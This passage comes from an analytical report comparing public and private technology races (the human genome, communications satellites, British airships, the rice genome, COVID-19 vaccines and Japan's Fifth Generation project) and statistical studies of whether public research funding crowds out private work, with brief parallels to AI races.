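The laboratories later repaired most of this damage. In 2004 the consortium reported that the finished sequence had 341 gaps, down from about 150,000 in the draft, and roughly one error per 100,000 letters. It covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains most genes.

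### Whether the shortcut was worth it

Phil Green disagreed with the popular view that Celera's competition had been good for the project. In *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* (Maher, 2002), he says that competition "has the downside of encouraging shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result". Green had felt the temptation himself, writing in an email shortly after Celera's launch that releasing something a year before Venter would have "significant political advantages", provided the project could defend its usefulness. *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), Ashley Smart's investigation for Undark, quotes the email.

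Defenders of the draft reply that researchers could use it at once. James Scott of the Hammersmith Hospital in London used early, unfinished data from chromosome 22 to identify seven new genes relevant to heart disease, and Tom Maniatis at Harvard searched the new data every night for genes active in nerve cells. But these examples mainly support daily release, which the project had adopted before it decided to make a draft. The better argument for the draft is that it covered more of the genome. Someone looking for a particular gene would usually rather have it in pieces than wait two more years for a perfect copy. Sulston also wanted to prevent as much sequence as possible from being patented.

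Green's warning proved too pessimistic about the public sequence. The laboratories had agreed on a standard for finished sequence before the race, and funders kept paying until they met it. If Congress had declared the job done in June 2000, he might have been right. Celera had no plan to finish its own sequence, so any shortcuts in its data were more likely to last.

Rivalry also made it harder for public scientists to be honest about quality. In April 2000, just after Celera said it had completed its sequencing, Collins told a conference not to believe anyone who claimed to have finished the genome within the next two years. Celera's shares fell, and Collins's department then said he had not criticized the company. Sulston writes "Yes, we were just a bunch of phonies!" about the project's part in the premature announcement that June.

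### One donor's DNA

In 1996 project leaders learned that scientists had prepared several of the project's DNA samples without any formal consent process or ethical review, a shortcut that finishing the sequence did not correct. Some of the DNA was rumoured to come from project scientists. Collins and Patrinos drew up stricter rules for new samples. Scientists would not know who the donors were, and donors would not know whether a laboratory had used their DNA. The genome would also combine DNA from many people, so each donor would be harder to identify and there would be less reason to try.

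In spring 1997, 20 volunteers gave blood at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York. Their consent form said the researchers expected "no more than 10%" of the final sequence to come from any one donor. Pieter de Jong, who ran the laboratory, chose one man's sample and one woman's at random. De Jong's team used the man's blood to make a clone library, a collection of bacteria that carry copied fragments of the donor's DNA. The library and its anonymous donor are both known as RP11.

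The RP11 library was very good and had been available since August 1997. It supplied 74 percent of the public draft. The man whose DNA was used to make it is still the source of more than 70 percent of the most widely used versions of the reference genome, which doctors and researchers compare with other people's DNA.

In September 1998, the month the project announced its faster schedule, its leaders were planning to take 60 to 90 percent of the genome from a single library. Collins wrote to colleagues that the consent form worried him. He noted that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid using more of RP11's DNA, but asked, "how far can we push this?" The laboratory had kept no record of which sample came from whom, so getting RP11's permission would have meant asking all ten male donors and hoping none objected.

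In October, Collins joined a conference call with the chair of Roswell Park's ethics board. According to another participant's notes, he said that a 10 percent limit would devastate the project's momentum. Days later, the board voted unanimously against trying to contact the donors. It argued that the form had expressed an expectation, not a guarantee, and that a search might reveal who RP11 was. It also thought that delaying the genome would itself be unethical, because so many people could benefit from it.

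The project's leaders disagree about why they relied on one person's DNA. Collins and Eric Green, who later succeeded him as head of the genome institute, say the main reason was that combining DNA from ten people would have caused errors. Collins told Undark that Celera was "not the driving factor at all" in the hurry to finish, but Patrinos says, "We were panicking." Waterston remembers the technical problem as minor and says Celera left no time to wait for other libraries, and de Jong agrees.

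The records fit Waterston's account better. De Jong had not finished his second library by September 1998, and in October the team making libraries at the California Institute of Technology said it had heard there was little interest in more of them. But laboratories had by then been receiving RP11 for more than a year, so they may have begun to depend on it before Celera existed. The notes of the October call partly support Collins. They record that he wanted speed in order to find disease genes and, as Undark describes them, do not mention Celera.

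Some colleagues objected at the time. In November 1998 Olson wrote to Collins that he was "deeply distressed" to hear the director of a major centre argue that a consent form did not mean what it said.

Most of the ethicists and lawyers who spoke to Undark doubted that RP11 had suffered any concrete harm. Anyone with a sample of his DNA could match it to the published genome whether he had supplied 7 percent or 70 percent of it. But several thought the board should have let the project try to reach the donors. Paul Appelbaum, an expert on medical ethics at Columbia University, said that breaking a written promise could damage trust in research even if it did not put the donor at greater risk.

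The project's 2001 paper said that its donors were anonymous and that laboratories had chosen them by a kind of lottery. Six of the eight libraries it named were older ones that had caused the concern in 1996. One came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had donated it to science but had not specifically agreed to this use. Four came from de Jong himself, who had made them in 1993 because he was in a hurry to apply for grants. Competition with Celera may have discouraged the project from replacing those samples, but it cannot explain how they were collected.

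Collins told Undark it would have been better to be more open about the donors, but he did not consider it a major issue. Patrinos now thinks the project should tell everyone what happened. Collins and Green say the ethics board's decision prevents them from notifying the donors. Notifying them would be difficult anyway, because Roswell Park no longer has the consent forms and de Jong does not know where they are.

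Celera said its DNA came from five unnamed donors. Venter later revealed that he was one of them and that most of the sequence was his. As the company's president, he understood the risks better than any volunteer, so there was little doubt about his consent. But the public project had tried to avoid choosing its own scientists as donors, partly because critics might call that elitist.

### How far the parallel with safety goes

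Consent is the closest equivalent to a safety rule in the genome race, since it protected donors, who had nothing to gain from winning. The public project weakened that protection within months of Celera's launch, so public funding doesn't guarantee caution. The federally funded groups in Hill and Stein's study of proteins cut fewer corners than other scientists, but they also cared less about being first. The genome laboratories, by contrast, believed that if they lost to Celera, they could lose their funding and the genome could end up under private control.

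During the race, the project upheld its quality standard better than its promise to donors. The standard set a number for the laboratories to reach, and other scientists could check the published data against it. The 10 percent limit was only an expectation, and the donors had no way of knowing that the project had exceeded it. The ethics board was supposed to protect the donors, but it made its decision days after its chair had spoken to the head of the agency paying for the work.

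The genome race differs from an AI race because the laboratories could correct a flawed draft. They told users it was incomplete and spent almost three years improving it, while researchers were already benefiting from it. The breach of consent is harder to undo, but it probably added little to the risk for RP11. In the models of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan, one disaster can destroy what every competitor hoped to gain. A public AI project that took similar shortcuts might not get the chance to fix them.

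## Other races between public and private programmes

In the genome race, the public project had an eight-year head start, and both sides produced information that anyone could copy. Few other races share those conditions. In the six cases below, governments competed with firms, bought from them, used their data or only announced a goal.

### Communications satellites, 1960–65

In the mid-1950s John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, estimated that a communications satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable could carry 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million. Pierce wondered if a satellite would be worth a billion dollars.

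In 1960, AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental communications satellite, intending to build a commercial system soon afterwards. Whalen recounts in *Communications Satellites* that the government had no policy for such a request. Congress disliked duplicated work, so NASA had worked only on satellites that reflected radio signals and left the military to develop satellites that amplified them.

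By the middle of 1961, three civilian communications satellite projects were under way. AT&T was building Telstar and would pay NASA to launch it. NASA had hired RCA to build Relay and Hughes Aircraft to build Syncom. Telstar and Relay would orbit a few thousand miles up and cross the sky quickly, so continuous service would need dozens of satellites, as well as ground antennas that could follow them. Syncom would orbit at more than 20,000 miles, where a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth and stays above roughly the same region. NASA lists seven satellites launched under these projects between July 1962 and August 1964, five of them its own.

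AT&T was the first to succeed, with its communications satellite Telstar 1 in July 1962. But it already had a monopoly on international telephone calls, and some people feared that the monopoly would extend into space, according to Space.com's *Telstar*. That year Congress created Comsat, a regulated private company that would run the American side of a global system. AT&T could own shares in Comsat but could not build its own international system. In 1964 Comsat and its foreign partners formed Intelsat, in which Comsat held more than half of the votes, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Intelsat was close to a single project for international satellites, and some writers now propose it as a model for AGI.

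Comsat had raised $200 million, enough for dozens of medium-orbit satellites. AT&T and RCA jointly offered it a design that combined the best of Telstar and Relay. Comsat turned them down, partly because of the cost, and bought a version of Syncom. This satellite, Early Bird, launched in April 1965 and provided almost ten times the capacity of the submarine cables for about a tenth of the price.

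Public action probably delayed the first commercial satellite service by a year at most, and perhaps not at all, although almost three years separate Telstar 1 from Early Bird. Telstar 1 stopped working after seven months, and Telstar 2, a near copy, did not fly until May 1963. A commercial system would have needed dozens of more durable satellites, and AT&T could hardly have launched them much before 1965.

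The case that the government sped up the better design is stronger. In 1962 the military cancelled Advent, its own satellite for the 24-hour orbit, because it was too heavy for any reliable rocket. Many people concluded that the whole approach had failed. Hughes had begun its much lighter design with its own money, but it needed a launch and a customer, and NASA supplied both. If AT&T had been the only buyer, it would have had little reason to back a rival's satellite over its own. SpaceNews describes AT&T's Telstar 1 as a technical dead end for the industry. The main alternative explanation is that Hughes's design was so much cheaper that any operator, including AT&T, would eventually have adopted it.

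Knowledge moved fairly freely between the projects. All three satellites used amplifying tubes from a manufacturer who had trained at Bell Laboratories. AT&T had persuaded its European partners to build ground stations for Telstar, and NASA extended these arrangements to its own satellites, so six countries outside the United States had stations ready when Early Bird launched. There is no sign that anyone cut corners on safety.

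Intelsat may have slowed the later development of satellite communications. It had no competitor in the international market until the second half of the 1980s. Within the United States, the television network ABC proposed its own satellite system in 1965, but the first American domestic satellite did not fly until 1974, two years after Canada's.

### British airships, 1924–30

In 1922 Dennistoun Burney, a member of Parliament, proposed a private fleet of airships to connect the British Empire. In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government replaced his scheme with a plan for two experimental ships. The Air Ministry's Royal Airship Works would build R101, and the Airship Guarantee Company, a subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers, would build R100 at a fixed price. Both ships had to meet the same specification, and newspapers called them the socialist ship and the capitalist ship.

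The two competing design teams exchanged few ideas. Nevil Shute, R100's chief calculator and later a novelist, recalls in his memoir *Slide Rule* (1954) that in five years the teams' leaders never met or wrote to each other about their common problems.

Both ships first flew in late 1929, about two years late. R101 was so heavy that it could lift only about 35 tons of fuel, passengers and other load instead of the planned 60. R100 flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. The Royal Airship Works meanwhile cut R101 in two and inserted a section with an extra gasbag. R101 left for India on the evening of 4 October with the air minister, Lord Thomson, on board. Early the next morning it hit the ground near Beauvais in northern France and burned. Of the 54 people on board, 48 died, including Thomson.

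A court of inquiry into the loss of the airship R101, led by the lawyer and politician John Simon, reported in March 1931. Its main conclusion was that a forward gasbag had suddenly lost gas while a strong down-current pushed the ship toward the ground. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) praises the court for reaching this conclusion by elimination and experiment. The court also inferred that nothing serious had gone wrong before 2 a.m., because the crew changed watch then as usual. According to The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry*, the captain would not have let tired men leave their posts if he had known of an emergency.

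R101 was poorly tested. After the rebuilding it made only one flight, of about 17 hours in calm weather, and an engine fault prevented the planned full-speed trial. In July an inspector at the works, Frederick McWade, had warned that the gasbags were rubbing against the frame. His superior consulted the official in charge of building R101, who replied that padding would solve the problem. The Air Ministry issued the ship's certificate of airworthiness two days before departure, although the outside scientists checking the design had not finished their final report. *Report of the R. 101 inquiry* (Simon, Moore-Brabazon and Inglis, 1931) concluded that R101 would not have left that evening if public policy had not made the flight seem so desirable.

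Shute blamed the rivalry. He argued that after R100 returned from Canada, the public team had to reach India or lose its future. He had worked for the private side and disliked state enterprise, but the pressure he describes was real, since the government was unlikely to keep paying for two designs. The order of events points more strongly to politics. Thomson insisted on the Indian schedule in mid-July, two weeks before R100 left for Canada, because he wanted to be back for a conference of the empire's prime ministers in October. R101 was also overweight before either flight. Politics set the date, though rivalry probably made it harder for the builders to ask for more time.

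R100 had to satisfy outside experts too. In May 1929 Samuel Hoare, then air minister, told Parliament that two scientists had almost finished examining its plans but had not yet reported (Hansard, 1929). However, R100's builders dealt with a ministry that was their customer and had no stake in their reputation. With R101, the ministry was judging its own work, and its minister had already made travel plans. A public project can therefore be less careful than a private one if the same department builds the technology and decides whether it is safe.

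The crash also left the private competitor with nothing to win. According to Hansard, MacDonald, by then prime minister again, told the House of Commons that the accident required a review of the whole programme. The government scrapped R100 later in 1931, although it had flown safely, and Britain never opened an airship service. This outcome fits the assumption in AI race models that one competitor's disaster hurts all the others.

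### The rice genome, 1998–2004

The International Rice Genome Sequencing Project, a public consortium led by Japan, began in 1998 with a ten-year plan. It adopted the Human Genome Project's rules on data release and accuracy. The rice genome is only about 400 million DNA letters long, and its genes lie in much the same order as those of maize and wheat, so it interested seed companies as well as rice breeders.

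Two companies soon overtook the consortium by doing less thorough work. Monsanto announced a rough draft of the genome in 2000. In early 2001, Syngenta announced that it had sequenced more than 99 percent of the genome with Myriad Genetics. Dickson and Cyranoski (2001) report that the work took 18 months and that Myriad earned a $3 million bonus, as part of a $33 million deal, for finishing six months early. By then the consortium had finished about 5 percent of the genome and drafted another 25 percent.

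The rice genome consortium's leaders at first refused to change course. "We are not going to attempt to do a hurry-up, draft sequence," said Ben Burr, one of the coordinators, in Genome Biology's *Syngenta claims ownership of rice* (2001). But Takuji Sasaki, who led the project, worried that politicians would think the job was done and end the funding. He later wrote, in NARO's *Progress and future directions of the rice genome sequencing effort*, that Syngenta's announcement had brought "a sense of crisis". The consortium held a special meeting in June 2001 to find ways to go faster, and in October it agreed to complete a high-quality draft by the end of 2002.

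The consortium's deposits in the public databases sped up. They grew from 26 million letters to 137 million in the year to September 2001, or about 9 million a month. By February 2002 they had reached 240 million, a rise of about 20 million a month, though the two counts may not have used quite the same standard.

Syngenta's announcement seems to have made the public scientists want to speed up, but it was not the only reason they did. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Progress Report* (2001), US officials credited better sequencing technology, better ways of handling difficult stretches of DNA, more money from several countries, and Monsanto's data, but did not mention the announcement as a cause. Monsanto had shared its draft with the consortium, which made speeding up much easier. By April 2002, 30 percent of the public sequence was based on Monsanto's material, according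 to a consortium statement (IRGSP 2002).

Officials described the December 2002 draft of the rice genome as six years ahead of schedule, and CSREES's *U.S. Rice Genome Sequencing Project* does the same. However, the original 2008 date was for a finished sequence, which the consortium completed in late 2004, four years early, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *International Team Presents Finished Sequence of Rice Genome* (2005). Part of the apparent six-year gain therefore came from counting a draft as completion. The four-year gain also had several causes, so Syngenta may have contributed a year or two of it, or less.

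Syngenta's data became more open. In 2001 the company let academic scientists use them free of charge but required an option to license any resulting commercial invention. Adrian Dubock, a Syngenta executive, said that commercial money had created the company's lead and "we're looking for a reward". When Syngenta published its draft in *Science* in April 2002, it kept the data on its own website and on disc, as Celera had done on its own site a year earlier. Normile (2002) reports that scientists objected and that within about two months Syngenta agreed to give the data to the consortium to include in its public sequence.

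Syngenta could share its rice data without losing much because selling the data was not its main business. International trade accounts for only about 4 percent of the world's rice, and the company expected to earn its money from maize and wheat. It had also had more than a year to use the data before sharing them. By then the public consortium was months from completing its own draft, which would have ended most of Syngenta's advantage anyway.

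Speed did reduce quality. Another draft, which the Beijing Genomics Institute posted freely on the web, was in about 130,000 pieces, while the consortium had two-thirds of the genome in about 2,000 ordered pieces. Steve Briggs, who ran Syngenta's genomics institute, argued that more accuracy was pointless because another variety of rice would differ by about 1 percent anyway. This is a fair point about single letters, but not about missing or misplaced stretches. When the consortium later compared the drafts with its finished sequence, the Beijing version covered 69 percent of it and Syngenta's 78 percent. As with the human genome, the faults of the rushed drafts were fixed because a public programme had committed to finishing the sequence.

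### Firms that paid for public data, 1994–2001

Drug companies funded two free genetic databases, Merck's collection of gene fragments and the SNP Consortium's catalogue of genetic differences, to keep other firms from patenting the data. Merges (2004), in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*, calls such spending a "property-preempting investment".

Merck's collection, the Merck Gene Index, cost less than $10 million. Eisenberg (1996), in *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics*, compares this with the much larger sums other drug companies were paying for private data. SmithKline Beecham had promised $125 million for three years of exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' database, and Pfizer and Upjohn each paid $20 million to $25 million for shared access to a database from Incyte. Merck saved money by hiring a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis that public funds had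 already equipped.

By early 1996 the index had supplied over 75 percent of the human gene fragments in the main public database, and use of that database had grown by more than 1,000 percent in the months after the first release, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996).

The private databases kept their value for at least two years, although many observers had expected them to lose it. All but the first of Incyte's eight subscribers signed up after Merck had announced its plan, and BioWorld reported in autumn 1996 that Incyte had ten. Human Genome Sciences and SmithKline Beecham gave four more companies access to their database for at least $140 million over five years. The private databases were larger and came with better software, and their owners could add everything that Merck released. Free data reduce the prize much less when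 a company can still sell something better, as Celera also found before the public genome was complete.

Merck's effect on patents is harder to judge. Merges believes Merck's index made a tangle of patents on gene fragments less likely. Eisenberg, writing while the work was under way, points out that Merck started late and that American patent applications were secret, so other firms might already have claimed many of its fragments. The patent office had also rejected the NIH's applications for such fragments before the index existed, and it later tightened its rules. The office probably did at least as much as Merck to keep gene fragments free of patents.

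Five years later the SNP Consortium used the same approach for single-letter differences between people's DNA (SNPs), which researchers use as markers to find genes that contribute to disease. GlaxoSmithKline estimated that making a first map on its own would cost $250 million, according to the National Academies, so saving money was reason enough to contribute $3 million. California Healthline's *Human Genome* cites a Washington Post report that the consortium also wanted to stop firms such as Celera from patenting important differences. *Genomics in the public domain*, a paper on data policy, reports that members said they also thought regulators would more readily trust tests based on public markers.

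The SNP Consortium (1999) told the NIH in a briefing that it aimed to identify 300,000 SNPs in two years for $44 million. The NIH's own grants at the time had a target of about 56,000. The consortium gave its laboratories quarterly targets and could move work elsewhere if one fell behind. It set a target of 95 percent accuracy after a pilot study in which better software had cut false findings from about 15 percent to 5 percent. It eventually released 1.8 million SNPs, six times its goal.

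Much of that success depended on the public genome project. The consortium planned to place about three-quarters of its mapped SNPs by comparing them with the public draft sequence. In 2000 the two projects began working together, and NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, expected this to increase the consortium's output by up to half. The public draft is therefore the best alternative explanation for why so many SNPs were found early, since it would have made them easier to find no matter who paid for the work.

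Unusually for an open project, the consortium held back each SNP until it had mapped the SNP's position on the genome, so that nobody else could do the mapping and claim a patent. In the meantime it filed provisional patent applications to prove the date of discovery. Its members got no early access. Holding back data is slower than releasing it daily but may keep more of it free. Celera still built a private database of more than 3 million SNPs, and the consortium later hired the company to check some of its markers, according to Coghill.

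Paying for public data works when the buyers of a technology have more money than its sellers and would rather share the technology than risk losing it to one owner.

### COVID-19 vaccines, 2020

Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid for research, factories and doses but did not compete with the companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) notes that a vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop. The first two COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans within a year of the virus's discovery.

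Pfizer and Moderna offer a partial comparison. Pfizer developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech and took no research money from Warp Speed, though the US government had ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion and Germany had funded BioNTech. Moderna, a much smaller company, received nearly $1 billion for development as well as orders for doses. American regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer, a rich company with a guaranteed buyer, evidently did not need Warp Speed's research funding. The funding probably mattered more to Moderna, which had never brought a product to market and would have struggled to pay for a 30,000-person trial.

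Public funding was also not the only reason for the speed. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines for years, often with public money. The virus was spreading so fast that large trials produced clear results within months. Even without Warp Speed, the first vaccine might have come at about the same time, but with fewer doses and fewer alternatives if it had failed.

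Political pressure was the main threat to safety. President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine could be ready before the November election. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to approve any vaccine, had already authorized the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and then withdrawn the authorization. Regulatory Focus reports that these events increased fears that the agency would act too soon again.

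On 8 September the chief executives of nine vaccine developers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for approval or emergency use only after a large final-stage (Phase 3) trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective (Dyer, 2020). The text Pfizer published also required the trials to meet the standards of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge contained no penalties, and Regulatory Focus noted that companies could still apply using early results before their trials had ended. Despite the competition, AstraZeneca suspended a trial around the same time because a participant had become ill for unknown reasons, according to DW's *COVID vaccine producers pledge to stick to normal rules* (2020).

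The FDA then set a firmer limit in October, with guidance that asked for at least two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of a trial's participants. The White House had resisted the rule. Pfizer announced strong early results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the required data, so the rule seems to have delayed its application by less than two weeks.

This delay was easier to accept because every company faced the same requirement. A firm could not get ahead in the American market by observing its volunteers for less time, just as firms in Gan's model could not get ahead by hurrying under a common rule. Under the pledge, each firm had to trust its rivals, whereas the FDA could refuse an application. The FDA's rule did not apply in Russia, which had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before a Phase 3 trial, but companies that wanted to sell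 in the United States still had to follow it.

GAO found that the companies' methods were otherwise largely traditional, though some ran animal studies at the same time as their overlapping clinical trials. Pfizer and Moderna published their full trial plans in September, earlier than usual, and the FDA discussed the results in public, but manufacturing methods remained private. In its November 2020 report, GAO said that the FDA should be more open about the evidence behind emergency authorizations.

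### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981–92

In October 1981 Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a fifth generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors and successive kinds of chip. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, and might eventually understand speech and translate languages. Work began in 1982 at a central institute, and Japanese computer manufacturers sent engineers there. Japan spent roughly $400 million on the project over about a decade.

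Other governments reacted before Japan's programme had produced anything to copy. In 1983 Britain set up the Alvey Programme, worth £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. That year the American defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over a decade. The European Community started a programme called ESPRIT in 1984. American companies also formed a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and Congress relaxed the antitrust rules for such ventures. Together, foreign governments committed several times as much as Japan.

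The origins of many of these plans predate the announcement. European officials were already discussing joint research with the large electronics companies, and Japan's success in memory chips, which had nothing to do with reasoning machines, had alarmed American firms. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace the American programme largely to ambitions within DARPA, which found the Japanese threat useful when it asked Congress for money. The announcement gave officials who already wanted more funding an argument for it, and probably made the foreign programmes larger and brought them forward by a year or so.

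The programmes also had different goals. Alvey paid for chip design and software engineering, while DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots. Makers of specialised AI computers grew quickly in the early 1980s, but several existed before the Tokyo conference. Japan's institute built working parallel machines and gave away its software in 1992. By then ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted the new machines, and nobody had reached the original goals on language and reasoning.

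The response was therefore more a race to increase budgets than to build one technology. Nobody cut corners on safety, since the machines posed little danger, but officials on all sides promised more than their scientists could deliver. An announcement about a technology that seemed closer to completion might have had a stronger effect, because companies would have had something valuable to defend.

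### How the cases compare

| Case | Who moved first | Public role | Arrival time | Openness | Corner-cutting | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | AT&T | Competitor, then near-monopoly buyer | First service perhaps slightly later; better design sooner | Shared ground stations | No sign | Hughes's design was cheaper |
| Airships | Private proposal, then both teams together | Builder, customer and regulator | Both ships late; no service ever opened | Little exchange | Severe on R101 | A minister's timetable |
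| Rice genome | Public consortium | Public entrant | Finished four years early | Companies shared data, Syngenta late | In the drafts; public project finished the work | Better machines and Monsanto's draft |
| Merck and SNP data | Private database firms | Publicly equipped laboratories under contract | Public data sooner | High, with SNP release delayed on purpose | Little sign | Tighter patent rules and the public genome draft |
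| COVID-19 vaccines | Companies and public scientists | Funder, buyer and regulator | More vaccines and doses sooner | Trial plans open, manufacturing private | Limited by a common rule | Earlier research and rapid spread of the virus |
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | Sponsor whose plan foreign governments answered | Goals not reached | Software free at the end | Exaggerated promises | Existing plans and fear of Japanese chips |

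In several cases, public action probably made something useful arrive sooner, but the table is weak evidence that it usually does, because these are famous cases and not a random sample. Historians remember programmes with striking outcomes, such as R101, which crashed, and Early Bird, which worked. They are unlikely to have written about a public programme that ran beside a few firms and made no difference.

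The table also omits races that never started. A company that hears of a public project and decides not to compete rarely announces it, so the cases must understate how often public research discourages private work. Governments may also cancel a programme because a company seems certain to win, as Sasaki feared would happen with rice. Any technology that went unbuilt as a result would not appear in the table.

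The six rows also overlap, so they count as fewer than six separate observations. The rice project, the Merck index and the SNP Consortium took place in the same decade as the human genome race and used the same machines, and Washington University's sequencing centre took part in all four. Sequence data are also unusually easy to publish and check, so a method of sharing that worked for them may fail for a technology whose makers can keep it on their own computers and sell access to it.

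A fairer test would start with every technology that both a government and a company were considering in a given year and follow them all, including those that nobody built. Many would be unremarkable failures, and some of the companies would have dropped out before spending much.

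## Statistical studies of public funding, exclusivity and racing

Statistical studies are less likely than histories of famous programmes to leave out failures, because they follow thousands of grants, genes or proteins, including many that led nowhere. They can also estimate the counterfactual better if the researcher finds a natural experiment.

A natural experiment is an event that changes funding or access for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to how promising their work is, roughly as a coin toss would in a medical trial. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that if a government raises research spending to fight a recession, economists cannot easily separate the spending's effect on productivity from the recession's. The huge expansion of American space research during the rivalry with the Soviet Union is more informative, because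 the reasons for it had little to do with the economy.

The event may be less random than it looks. Even if it is random, the result applies only to the kind of change the event produced. A lucky grant to a university laboratory, for example, is very different from a government project that sets out to beat a company.

### Medical grants and private patents

In 2008 the NIH paid for 28 percent of American medical research, while drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59 percent. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used a quirk in the NIH's rules to test whether its grants displace the companies' work.

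Each committee of scientists scores and ranks grant applications in one area of science, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute covers a group of diseases. It orders the applications relevant to those diseases by their ranks within their own committees, then funds them from the top until its money runs out. Because the ranks come from different committees, an application just above the cutoff may be no better than one just below it.

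Suppose ten applications to the cancer institute fall near the cutoff, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, each asking for $2 million. If five of the ten were funded by chance, each area could expect two and a half grants, or $5 million. If two cell signalling applications and three tumour physiology applications succeed, cell signalling gets $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology gets $1 million more. Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for every area and year, using the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the years before or after, as one would expect if the windfalls were due to luck.

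The study covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and patents up to 2012. Many private patents cite research that the NIH paid for, but the companies might have done that research themselves if the NIH had not. The economists therefore counted all private patents in the same research area as the grants, including those that had no link to NIH funding. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more private patents, or one for every $3.7 million. If public research had merely displaced private research, the total would have stayed the same.

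The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. A simpler method, which controls for trends in each disease and each branch of science, gives a more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but this method assumes that the NIH did not favour areas just as they were becoming more promising. The two results make it unlikely that NIH grants crowded out private research completely.

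These results are compatible with some crowding out, however. Azoulay and colleagues point out that companies could produce more patents while spending less on research. They might hire scientists whom the NIH had trained, or learn from public results which projects were worth pursuing.

More patents also do not necessarily mean that medicines arrive sooner. Only 2 percent of the private patents in the sample belonged to drugs that had reached final-stage trials or the market. The benefits were slow to appear. Within ten years, patents had cited research from only about a fifth of the grants awarded in the early 1980s and nearly two fifths of those awarded in the early 1990s. About half of the extra patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a government would have had trouble targeting this kind of spending to win a particular race.

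The windfalls were also unexpected. No public project had been announced, so companies could not rush to finish before one or abandon a field to it. The figure of 2.7 patents therefore mostly reflects the value of free knowledge and trained people, and includes hardly any reaction to a new competitor.

### Defence budgets and private spending

Military budgets provide another natural experiment. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines what happens to firms' own research spending when the government pays for more research in their industry. Defence research budgets rise and fall with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, but aerospace always receives a large share and textiles a small one. When the United States increased military research after the attacks of September 2001, the economists could use each industry's usual share to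 predict how much extra it would get, without considering how promising its technology had become.

In a study whose final version appeared in 2025, Moretti and colleagues applied this method to 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and to French firms from 1980 to 2015. A 10 percent rise in government-funded research led firms to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. In 2002, the US government spent about $3.0 billion on defence research in the aerospace industry, and the estimates imply that this brought in $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar.

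The main weakness of the design is that a military build-up brings orders for aircraft and weapons as well as research contracts, and firms may do more research to win those orders. The study cites work by the economist Mirko Draca that links American defence orders to more patenting and research by firms, so research funding may not account for the whole effect.

These firms, like those in most of the older studies, were government suppliers. A public contract can pay for a laboratory that the firm then uses for its own projects, or support a firm that cannot borrow, but a public laboratory that competes with the firm provides neither benefit.

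The findings on foreign firms are more relevant to a race. When one government paid for more research in an industry, private research in that industry also rose in other countries. For example, German chemical companies would spend more on research after the American government increased its funding for chemical research, even though they received none of the money. Moretti and colleagues think that knowledge and skilled people probably crossed the border. The German companies might also have been trying to keep up with subsidised American competitors, and spending figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a public project could speed up foreign firms even if it slowed domestic ones.

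The studies of medical grants and defence budgets come closer to controlled experiments than those David, Hall and Toole reviewed, and they also point toward crowding in. Crowding in is therefore the better guess for grants and contracts, at least when the supply of scientists and equipment can grow.

### When people and equipment are scarce

Goolsbee's finding that scientists' pay rose is the main reason to doubt the size of these effects. Most research spending goes on salaries, so higher pay can absorb much of any increase in funding. Goolsbee used wages that American scientists and engineers reported in a large household survey. Federal spending changed for everyone at the same time, so other causes of higher demand for scientists in those years could explain part of the rise in pay.

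The defence study measures spending, so part of the increase it found may be higher pay. If scientists' pay rose by 2 percent, firms that spent 5.5 percent more would do only about 3.5 percent more research. Goolsbee thought conventional estimates might be 30 to 50 percent too high. If this one is, the true rise in private research is about 4 percent.

Azoulay and colleagues avoid this problem by counting patents, but they compare different areas of medicine in the same year. If NIH money raised the pay of biologists everywhere, companies in every area would face higher costs, and the comparison would not reveal the damage. Natural experiments are good at measuring effects on the field that gets the money, but much worse at measuring costs that spread across the whole economy, such as crowding out through higher pay.

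How much private firms lose depends on how supply responds to price. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and $\varepsilon_D$ the percentage by which private firms then cut their purchases. For each unit that a small public project buys or hires, private firms lose

$$\frac{\varepsilon_D}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D}$$

units. If $\varepsilon_D = 1$ and supply barely responds, with $\varepsilon_S = 0.2$, a project that hires 100 researchers takes 83 of them from private firms. If supply has years to respond and $\varepsilon_S$ rises to 2, it takes only 33.

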